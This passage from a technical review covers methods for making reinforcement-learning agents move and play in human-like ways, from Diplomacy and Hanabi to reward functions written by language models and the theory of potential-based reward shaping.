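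But judges disagreed about what a cue meant. Those who usually identified the person tended to associate smooth movement with people. Less accurate judges more often associated it with machines, apparently because they expected a machine to move perfectly. One judge thought that a character that bumped into a wall and then corrected itself must be human, since players do this when they look away for a moment. The penalty for hitting walls would discourage this behaviour. Experience with video games did not make judges more accurate.

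Some cues to human-likeness appear only when people play with or against an agent. A video of one character walking alone, for example, cannot show whether it adapts to another player. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people fought teams of computer-controlled opponents and chose the most human-like kind. Nine chose agents that planned with a language model and carried out the plans with reinforcement learning. Five chose agents that used reinforcement learning alone, and one chose a behaviour tree, a common form of scripted game logic. Players said opponents seemed human when they adapted to the player's behaviour or picked up health items when weak. The sample is small, and no agent scored above the neutral point for human-likeness.

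### How far the result reaches

Milani and colleagues' agent passed the test on one task and one map. The videos were short, averaging 8.3 seconds for the symbolic agent and 15.3 for the hybrid. The researchers suspect that judges were less certain about the symbolic agent because they saw so little of it. Judges also couldn't block the agent's path or distract it to see how it would respond.

The question was ambiguous. It asked about movement in the real world, but in a sample of 53 explanations, 11 clearly referred to how people control a game character and only two to how people really walk. The other 40 could have meant either. A sideways dodge might look human under one reading and strange under the other.

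The researchers also chose the penalties after seeing which faults gave the earlier agents away, and they could measure all three directly in the game. This is much easier than writing a reward for human-like behaviour in advance. Gran Turismo Sophy's designers likewise wrote penalties after test drivers complained. In the full game, with fighting and teamwork, a designer would have to find and correct many more faults, and some might not be simple to measure.

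### Learning movements from recordings

The finer steering suggests that the available actions, as well as the reward, can affect style. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* by learning the actions themselves from people. In their tasks, a simulated robot hand has to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball, rather than play a video game.

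They trained on nine-tenths of the 25 human demonstrations of each task. A network first compresses sequences of nine consecutive actions into a limited set of typical segments, which it can adjust to the current situation. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose among these segments instead of giving the hand a separate command at every step. The task reward stays the same, but the agent can earn it only through movements similar to those people made.

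The team tried the method with three standard learning algorithms. Nineteen judges watched each agent beside a human demonstrator on all four tasks and chose the one they thought was human. If the judges could not tell an agent from a person, it would fool them 50 percent of the time.

| Algorithm | Judges fooled, ordinary actions (%) | Judges fooled, human segments (%) | Task success, ordinary actions (%) | Task success, human segments (%) |
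|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 24 | 39 | 68 | 52 |
| SAC | 19 | 34 | 19 | 28 |
| IQL | 13 | 32 | 14 | 39 |

The human segments made every agent more convincing, but they reduced the success of the strongest algorithm, RLPD, mainly because it hammered the nail in only 56 percent of trials instead of 100. Its success on the door task fell only slightly, from 96 to 93 percent. With ordinary actions, RLPD opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that it "opened the door rudely". With human segments, it gripped and turned the handle.

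Judges also compared the agents with one another and with people. People won 74 percent of the time and the best agent won 71 percent, which Guo and colleagues describe as comparable. Both averages include easy wins over weaker agents. When judges compared the best agent directly with a person, they chose the person 61 percent of the time. A follow-up, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), used 22 judges, who performed close to chance on the pen task and often found no reliable cue.

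Models can also learn movement in a complete game from player data. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a model that imitates players from professional matches in a team shooting game. Evaluators produced 120 rankings of real players, the learned model, a rule-based controller and the game's bots. Real players came first, but the model matched the evaluators' expectations of human movement significantly more often than the controller or the bots did. Experts noticed that it had learned some teamwork, such as attacking an enemy who was already fighting someone else. It also sometimes played too passively.

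### Self-play conventions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Only one player can win, but players can rarely win without help. In the "no-press" version they may not talk, so they have to show their intentions through their orders.

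Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, without human games. If nobody wins outright, a player with C centres receives

C² ÷ (the sum of the squares of all players' centres)

so seven equally strong players would average 14.3 percent each. DORA learned from this score alone, with no added terms. The method worked very well in a two-player version of the game, where DORA averaged 87 percent over 26 games against top human players.

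The full game gave a different result. One DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games, averaged 11.0 percent, while one SearchBot playing six DORAs averaged 1.1 percent. Two versions of DORA from separate training runs were also incompatible. One averaged 7.5 percent against six copies of the other, and the other averaged 3.2 percent in the reverse case.

The likely explanation is that the game has many equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average against anyone. That guarantee does not hold with seven players. For example, two allies may take a province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Either ally can take either role, but the plan fails if both support. Agents trained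 by self-play can settle on one convention while people use another.

DORA's problem was therefore the equilibrium it learned, rather than its reward. Unlike a badly weighted walking reward, DORA's reward was unshaped, and it was the same score that human players try to maximise.

### Anchoring the agent to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the same score but added a penalty for departing from a model of human play, much like the human anchor in driving. At each turn, their method plans by repeatedly adjusting every player's probabilities for the possible actions. These approach

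π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that the human model gives to action a, Q(a) is the expected score and λ is the strength of the anchor. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose people choose action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent. If both lead to the same expected score, the planned policy keeps those proportions. If B's expected score is one percentage point higher, the policy chooses B 11 percent of the time when λ is 0.1, 23 percent when λ is 0.01 and almost always when λ is 0.001. With a weak anchor, the policy therefore follows human habits when the actions are nearly tied and departs from them when another action is clearly better.

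The trained agent, Diplodocus, plans as if some players follow human habits closely and others pursue the score more freely, with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own action with λ at 0.0001, which hardly restricts it to human habits. Much of the benefit of the human data probably comes from better predictions of other players and better estimates of how a position will turn out. In driving, by contrast, the anchor directly penalises the agent's own unusual actions.

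An agent that first imitated people and then learned by self-play without an anchor moved away from human play during training. In games among a varied group of agents, its average score was 15 percent, compared with 13 percent for DORA and 28 to 29 percent for two versions of Diplodocus.

The team then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The agents included DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which was trained by playing against a model that imitates people. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents, and covers the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

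| Agent | Games | Average score (%), with standard error | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27 ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26 ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23 ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13 ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

DORA scored close to an equal share, so it was a mediocre player among people. Diplodocus scored about twice as much, but the gaps between it and both BRBot and the best human players are within the margin of error. The tournament is therefore better evidence that human data helped than that an anchor is the best way to use it.

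Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. They criticised DORA for attacking too many neighbours at once and failing to expect revenge. Their opinions of the agents varied widely, partly because each saw different games. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low described Diplodocus-High as "A boring human, but a human nonetheless", and named it as the agent they would least like to work with.

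### Human conventions and varied partners

The card game Hanabi depends even more on shared conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on limited hints from teammates. Self-play agents have averaged 24.61 points out of 25, but according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), they often do badly with new partners who don't share their private meanings for the hints.

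To test partners cheaply, the team built substitutes for human players from 147,621 recorded games. They trained the substitutes through self-play while keeping them close to human play, much as in the driving studies. These players were stronger than pure imitators and still followed human conventions. But all the recordings come from one online community with its own published conventions, so an agent that cooperates well with the substitutes might still confuse people who play Hanabi without those conventions.

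Agents do not always need human data to learn to cooperate. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals together. They first used self-play to train partners in many kitchens, and kept early and late versions so that the partners would vary in skill. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of them. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner.

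In the final test, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent earned the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. Players also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and said it got in their way the least.

None of the six agents had learned from human play, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human anchor would have worked better. Overcooked is also a much smaller game than Diplomacy, where a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions in a turn. Training with varied partners can prepare an agent for many of the ways two people might share a kitchen, but it is much less likely to cover the conventions people use in Diplomacy.

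## Reward functions written by language models

The failures in the earlier sections might be the fault of the people who wrote the rewards. Most designers work by trial and error, and a more patient designer who knew more about gaits might have written a reward that produced a natural walk. Language models make it possible to test this, because they can write hundreds of reward functions and were trained on a lot of text about how people move and drive. If their rewards also lead to odd behaviour, the designers' lack of skill or patience does not fully explain the failures.

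### How Eureka writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for most later systems. Their program uses GPT-4 and works as follows.

1. The language model reads a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the simulator code that lists what a reward can measure.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each made up of separate terms.
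3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward that runs without errors.
4. A fixed formula, the fitness function, scores each policy on the task. For the humanoid, the score is forward speed.
5. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and tells the model how each term's value changed during training. If a term hardly changed, the model may rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
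6. The model writes 16 revised rewards, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

The team ran this search five times per task, generating 400 reward functions for each. On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. When the model received only the overall score, without the term-by-term report in step 5, the average result on a group of nine tasks fell by 29 percent.

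People are therefore not the best reward writers, at least as measured by the fitness function. But a fitness function that measures only speed doesn't measure whether the humanoid runs well, and it can even discard rewards that produce better style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a humanoid trained with a reward for speed alone bounds at 7 metres per second, while one also rewarded for keeping its torso upright runs normally at 6. The program keeps the first reward, and all 16 rewards in the next round are revisions of it.

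### From a prompt to code

A person who hears "walk forward" will face the way they are going and use both legs. The instruction mentions neither, because the speaker and the listener already share an idea of walking. A reward function has no listener to fill in what it leaves out. If no term depends on which way the robot faces, training will give up facing forward for the smallest gain in speed. (FB-CPR partly avoids this by using the reward as a prompt for policies that have already learned from human movement.)

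A language model can fill in some of what the prompt leaves out. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues used one to write rewards for an agent that would win races with good sportsmanship. Of the 200 rewards they analysed, 91 percent penalised jerky or inhuman movement, although the prompt did not mention it. But the model can include only what the simulator measures, and it has to guess how much each term should count.

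### The BIRD benchmark

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, tests how well such methods work. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods in one program and compares six of them, including Eureka, on 21 simulated tasks. Ten are tabletop tasks for a robot arm, from the Meta-World collection. Five are standard control problems in the MuJoCo simulator. In four, from Assistax, a robot arm helps a person, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch. The last two, walking and crawling, come from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

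Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, usually eight per round for five rounds. It was never shown the reward function supplied with each task, which the paper calls the reference reward, but most of the methods used either that reward or a measure of task success to choose between candidates. The paper's two new methods, which combine a few simple design choices, scored highest overall.

Two authors then watched 257 clips of the trained policies and rated each for completion and, except on the MuJoCo tasks, for naturalness. No method, including the two new ones, consistently achieved both completion and naturalness on the humanoid and assistive tasks.

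The humanoid results show most clearly what a written reward can miss. Sferrazza and colleagues define walking as moving forward at about 1 metre per second without falling, and crawling as moving at the same speed inside a tunnel. The reference reward for walking combines terms for upright posture, standing height, speed and weak control signals. It measures speed along a fixed direction in the simulated world, so a robot can earn the reward while facing the other way.

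Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the human-written reference reward, but the robots flailed wildly and raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether reinforcement learning had found strange solutions to a sound reward, the team wrote two movement programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the nine learned policies, which showed that the reference rewards were at fault.

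The two scripted movements reveal different faults. A robot rocking in place isn't doing the task, and a better measure of the task would detect this. BIRD's main comparison scores these tasks by average forward speed, which is close to zero for a robot that stays in place. The backwards hop would probably still pass because the robot travels at the right speed, so ruling it out would require a term for the manner of walking.

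The other 58 policies are weaker evidence, because a robot that can barely stay up looks unnatural whatever its reward. The humanoid got the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, but raters also thought it had mostly failed at the task, with an average completion of 0.10 out of 1. Sferrazza and colleagues had found that leading algorithms struggled even to learn to walk on their benchmark.

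The problem was less severe outside the humanoid tasks. Across the whole study, raters gave 75 clips a high completion score, and only 11 of those a low naturalness score. An arm has fewer odd ways to close a drawer than a humanoid has to cross a room, and on the tabletop tasks, naturalness ratings rose fairly closely with the benchmark score (correlation 0.71).

The ratings have limits. The raters did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The correlations between raters, 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, are based on only 24 and 17 clips that both had rated, so some of the gap between them could be due to chance. When a rater unknowingly saw the same clip twice, the two scores correlated at 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness, so part of the disagreement about naturalness comes from each rater's inconsistency. Still, few people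 would call hopping backwards a natural walk, so the main finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions.

The BIRD team expects the gap between score and naturalness to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The study did not test this hypothesis by asking for natural movement.

### Letting a model watch the video

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could in principle detect that a robot is hopping backwards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to design rewards. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks, such as walking to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it to a target. After training, GPT-5 scores videos of each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score. RDA uses the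 explanations to revise the reward.

With Eureka's reward, the humanoid delivered the package by throwing it, whereas with RDA's reward it pushed the package as instructed. Eureka used numerical feedback, which could show that the package had arrived but not that it had been thrown. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka and succeeded at about the same rate.

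Another model, GPT-4.1, judged how closely each policy followed its instruction. This gave RDA an advantage because, unlike Eureka, it had already used a similar judge to select its rewards. Lee and colleagues also wrote the humanoid instructions themselves and specified the manner of pushing. Their result shows that a model watching video can help enforce a manner stated in the instruction, but it is weaker evidence about the many things an instruction leaves out.

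Some faults are also invisible on video. One policy in the BIRD study, trained to scratch a patient's itch, earned a high reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object, and enough to cause severe pain. A viewer sees only one arm touching another. The simulator measures the force, and the reference reward includes terms for it, but those terms evidently had too little effect on the total.

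The table compares the two human raters' completion scores with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo control | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistive arm | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

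The last two correlations are low for opposite reasons. On the assistive tasks, people were too generous because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. On the humanoid tasks, they saw that the robot wasn't walking, which the reward didn't capture. Force is therefore hard to judge from video, though people can spot a badly wrong gait.

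A model may be a less perceptive judge than a person. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were. On high-scoring policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. Some of that error could reflect flaws in the benchmark, but the human raters disagreed with it less. The model scored completion, so the study doesn't show how well a model rates naturalness.

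The judge also received only 20 still images from each trial. A humanoid trial in HumanoidBench lasts 20 seconds (1,000 control steps at 50 per second), so the judge received about one image per second. A person walking normally takes about two steps in that time. Such images can show a crouch or an outflung arm, but hardly the rhythm of the steps or a tremor. In some clips, the camera angle hid the result of the task, but the judge scored them anyway. The BIRD team noticed this only when people looked at the videos.

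Giving the judge measurements as well as images may help. In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4.1 agreed with human choices between two agents 63 percent of the time when given only video, 71 percent when given only driving data and 74 percent when given both. People who saw only the video agreed with one another 79 percent of the time, so GPT-4.1 was missing something visible on screen, though a newer model might miss less.

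### Human comments on a gait

A designer can also ask a person, rather than a model, to judge the video. Ma and colleagues tried this with Eureka on the running humanoid. After each round, a person watched the result and described the fault in everyday language, and GPT-4 revised the reward. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

| Round | Main changes to the reward | Resulting behaviour or comment |
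|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, with penalties for effort, joints at their limits and falling | Jumped forward from a squat |
| 2 | Terms for alternating legs, an upright torso and keeping the feet on the ground | Waddled like a duck, with its torso very low |
| 3 | More reward for an upright torso, a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso | Hopped on one foot |
| 4 | Penalties for uneven use of the legs and fast rotation | The person noticed that the low-torso penalty had disappeared |
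| 5 | Low-torso penalty restored | Became the final version |

Twenty students from outside the project then compared a video of the final runner with one of the runner from Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by comments, although it was slightly slower. The test was small, with only one pair of videos, and the automatic search had selected its reward for speed alone. But it shows that a written reward can produce a better gait when someone watches the runner and criticizes how it moves, much as test drivers' complaints led to Sophy's hand-tuned penalties.

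The sequence also shows how indirect the method is. Each comment removed one fault, but training then produced another, because squatting, waddling and hopping all satisfied the reward terms used at the time. None of the ten terms in the final reward describes how the arms should swing.

The code did not always match its labels either. One line is supposed to penalise having both feet off the ground, but according to the published list of observations, it reads the forces at two joints, and the foot sensors come later in the list. The mistake may have helped, since a runner has both feet off the ground at some point in every stride. A reader who trusted the labels would have misunderstood this reward, even though people often recommend written rewards because anyone can read them.

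### Searching with human preferences

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) starts from the observation that people know more than they can put into words. A passenger may recognise good driving without being able to list what makes it good. REvolve therefore uses human judgements in place of a fitness function. In each round, ten evaluators each choose the video they prefer from each of 20 pairs and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. REvolve converts their choices into scores using Elo ratings and passes the ticked comments to GPT-4.

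REvolve also keeps many rewards, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. GPT-4 makes new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. It can therefore reuse a useful term from a reward whose policy looks good but has some other weakness.

A new group of evaluators compared the best policies from each method. The "automatic" versions used a hand-written fitness function in place of people.

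| Source of the reward | Elo, driving | Elo, humanoid running | Elo, hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 123-point gap between the two versions of Eureka on the humanoid means evaluators would prefer the one with human feedback about two-thirds of the time. Human feedback improved both methods on all three tasks. The rewards written by human experts came last every time, even on driving, where the team had tuned the expert's weights with an exhaustive search. This is the best evidence that the limits of human designers are part of the problem. However, the standard expert reward for the humanoid was not meant to produce an attractive run,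 and the evaluators' overall preferences reflected both skill and style.

A human driver scored 1586 in the driving comparison, only 11 points above REvolve's policy, but this small gap does not show that the policy drives nearly as well. When Hazra and colleagues trained a new policy with the same reward in heavier traffic, it lasted 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. They suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which no reward term would fix. The evaluators had watched only 30- to 40-second clips on the original roads, so they could not have known how a policy trained with this reward would cope in heavier traffic.

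The method also requires a lot of human effort and computation. Each search uses 1,400 human judgements, in seven rounds of 200 comparisons. Each round of driving occupied 16 graphics processors for about 50 hours, so the team ran only two searches per task. None of these studies compared its rewards with a style reward learned from demonstrations.

### Sportsmanship from a prompt

The Gran Turismo study, led by Michel Ma (not Yecheng Jason Ma, who led *Eureka*), uses both AI and human judges. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards and the system trains agents on five of them. A vision-language model describes clips of the agents in pairs, and a language model uses the descriptions to choose the better agent in each pair. One of the researchers then watches the overall winner and writes comments, which go into the next prompt.

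The team ran the search ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
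| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments improved the agents' conduct more than the wider search did. Without comments, a prompt that explicitly asked for good sportsmanship usually produced an agent that hit other cars or left the track too much. A few rounds of comments produced agents that could compete with Sophy, whose reward had taken years to design.

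But the test of conduct measured only contact and time off the track, so an agent could block its rivals unfairly and still pass. The races were against the game's own drivers, and no stewards reviewed them.

Some styles needed much less help. A single search was enough when the team asked for an agent that drove in reverse as fast as possible, and again when they asked for one that drifted as much as possible. Unlike sportsmanship, driving backwards and sliding are recorded directly in the driving data.

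The weights were also a problem. The language model wrote similar terms each time, and the team could make most of the model's rewards score recorded driving almost exactly as the best one did by adjusting only the weights. When they retrained agents on two poor rewards adjusted this way, one agent improved, while the other finished higher than before but collided more often. The second agent's adjusted reward had agreed almost perfectly with a good reward on the recordings.

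Sony AI concludes that language models can automate reward design in structured settings where people can state the objective in words. Sportsmanship was easy to state, but the system became reliable only when a person watched the agents and explained what was wrong.

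## Why written rewards miss style, tested against the cases

Language models can write hundreds of rewards, and some score higher than the ones people write, but agents trained on them still flail their limbs and throw packages. So designers' lack of skill or patience is only part of the problem. Six other explanations each fit some of the cases. They overlap but call for different remedies.

### Many policies earn the same task reward

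A command to walk at 1 metre per second sets the torso's speed but not how the arms move. A huge number of policies satisfy it, and most look unnatural. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walk looks natural only if each of eight arm joints stays within a particular fifth of its range. Arm positions chosen at random would meet this condition about once in 390,000 tries. Training isn't random, but a reward for speed does little to steer it toward natural arm movement.

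Some of the cases fit this explanation well. Margolis and Agrawal's robot earned nearly the same speed reward whether it trotted or bounced on four stiff legs, and some of the odd humanoid gaits that Heess and colleagues saw scored as well as the normal ones.

If ties were the whole problem, the remedy would be cheap, because even a tiny style term breaks a tie. But the odd movement often scored higher. The A1 robot that vibrated its legs kept closest to the commanded speed, and the humanoid that rolled up the stairs got up them faster than the one that walked. Let T be the total task reward of a policy and S its total style reward. A style term with weight w makes the natural policy the better one only if

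w × (S_natural − S_odd) > T_odd − T_natural

With a tie, the right-hand side is zero and any positive weight is enough. Otherwise the weight must be large enough to overcome the odd policy's advantage, and the agent gets less task reward than it could have.

A third possibility is that the natural movement would score best but training never finds it. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run with its arms held still. Their basic reward had terms for speed and turning, plus general penalties for things like high torque and jerky commands. The robot learned to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this stance kept it from toppling sideways early in training. It kept the stance even though its trials often ended early in fast turns, so the fault may lie in the learning process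 rather than the reward.

### Shaping that is safe for the task cannot choose a style

Adding terms to a reward can lead an agent away from the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

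Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. The designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. One move forward and one back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does better to go back and forth forever than to reach the goal. The remedy is to give the positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in value at each move. A forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3, so the round trip earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

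Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The added term for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trial that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the added terms is

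[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms goes to zero as the trial goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the added terms change every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Trials that end need one more condition, usually that Φ is zero in every state that ends a trial (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

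The same arithmetic shows why this kind of term cannot favour a style. Suppose a designer wants a robot to walk upright and sets Φ to 1 when it is upright and 0 when it is crouching, with γ at 0.99. A crouching robot gains 0.99 when it stands up, then loses 0.01 at every step it stays upright, because 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. The discounted total of those losses is 0.99, so the robot gains nothing overall by standing up, the same as if it had crouched for ever. If the designer had instead given a reward of 1 for every upright step, standing up at once would have been worth 100, but the robot would have had a reason to stay upright even where crouching was better for the task.

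A more sophisticated formula does not avoid this problem. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good. An added term that never changes which policies are best must keep them equally good, so it must give every policy the same total reward. A term that rewards upright walking more than crouching fails this test. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based terms are the only added terms guaranteed to preserve which policies are best regardless of the environment's dynamics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that this remains true when the designer already knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that the agent's actions can affect which of the other transitions occur.

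Researchers have looked for more flexible kinds of safe shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward term into potential-based form, and a 2022 finding that the conversion can still change the best policy. The 2022 researchers proposed shrinking the added terms to zero by the end of training. Other methods add a bonus and subtract it before the trial ends. But any method that preserves the set of best policies also keeps the rolling robot's policy in that set.

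### Why safe shaping can still straighten a robot's legs

The theorem is about the best policy, which training rarely reaches. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based terms has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. Even a safe term can therefore determine which of several good gaits the agent settles on.

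The MIT Humanoid experiment is the best evidence for this. Jeon and colleagues added three style terms to their basic reward, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. They trained one set of policies with the terms added directly and another with the terms in potential-based form. Both versions corrected the inward-turned legs. Compared with training without style terms, the potential-based version scored slightly higher on the basic reward and the direct version scored slightly lower. When the team varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, the direct terms often made the agent neglect its task. The reward for a fixed, upright torso caused the most trouble, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the changes in weight.

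However, the team found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so they left it out and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). They acknowledge that this breaks the theorem. The term they used is equal to

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is safe. The rest is an ordinary style reward, with a hundredth of the weight when γ is 0.99. The legs may have straightened because of the hint or because of this small direct reward. The direct reward would be enough if running with straight legs barely reduced the robot's other rewards.

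Either way, the effect was limited to a style that sacrificed little of the basic reward. The robot's body stayed at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct terms, very close to the target, but ran at 0.639 metres with the potential-based terms, presumably because running taller earned more of the basic reward. A designer who wants a style that sacrifices more has to make it part of the agent's objective. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping shaping terms separate from the true reward and using only safe ones, which implies that style belongs in the true reward.

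This explains why style competes with the task, but not why written style rewards should do worse than learned ones. An adversarial motion prior also changes which policy is best. For example, a humanoid whose prior was trained only on walking clips kept walking when commanded to run.

### When style is a matter of proportions

Some features of human behaviour exist only across many repetitions. Suppose people walking down a corridor pass a pillar on the left 70 percent of the time and on the right 30 percent. To make a robot do the same, a designer might set a reward of 1.0 for passing on the left and 0.9 for passing on the right. A robot that copied the human proportions would average 0.97, while one that always went left would average 1.0, so the robot learns to go left every time. Setting equal rewards for both sides doesn't help, because the 70/30 split then averages no more than any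 other.

More generally, some goals cannot be expressed as any fixed reward. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows this for finite Markov decision processes, which are tasks with a limited number of states and actions, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It uses the fact that, for any fixed reward in such a task, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. One of the paper's examples is the goal of spreading the agent's time as evenly as possible over states and actions, which may require the agent to act randomly.

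A reward that changes with the agent's behaviour can do what a fixed reward can't. One such reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often people take an action to how often the agent takes it.

| Agent passes on the left | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 | log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 |
| 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of the time | log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 | log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 |

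An agent that goes left too often earns more reward by going right more, and this incentive disappears once it matches the human proportions. Zahavy and colleagues describe this kind of training as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other learns to maximise them. The agent's policy in any single round may match the human proportions poorly. For example, the best response to the rewards in the first row of the table is to go right every time. But the average policy over all rounds approaches the human proportions. They show that generative adversarial imitation learning, the forerunner of adversarial motion priors, fits this description.

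### Varied behaviour from a fixed reward

Maximum-entropy methods offer a reply. They change what the agent maximises, from the total reward to the total of

reward + λ × entropy

at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. It is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when every action is equally likely, and λ sets how much it counts. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the long-run value of the action. If the two sides of the pillar differ only in the payments of 1.0 and 0.9, the ratio of left to right is

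exp((1.0 − 0.9)/λ)

When λ is 0.118, the ratio is 7 to 3, so the same fixed rewards that made the first robot always go left now reproduce the human proportions.

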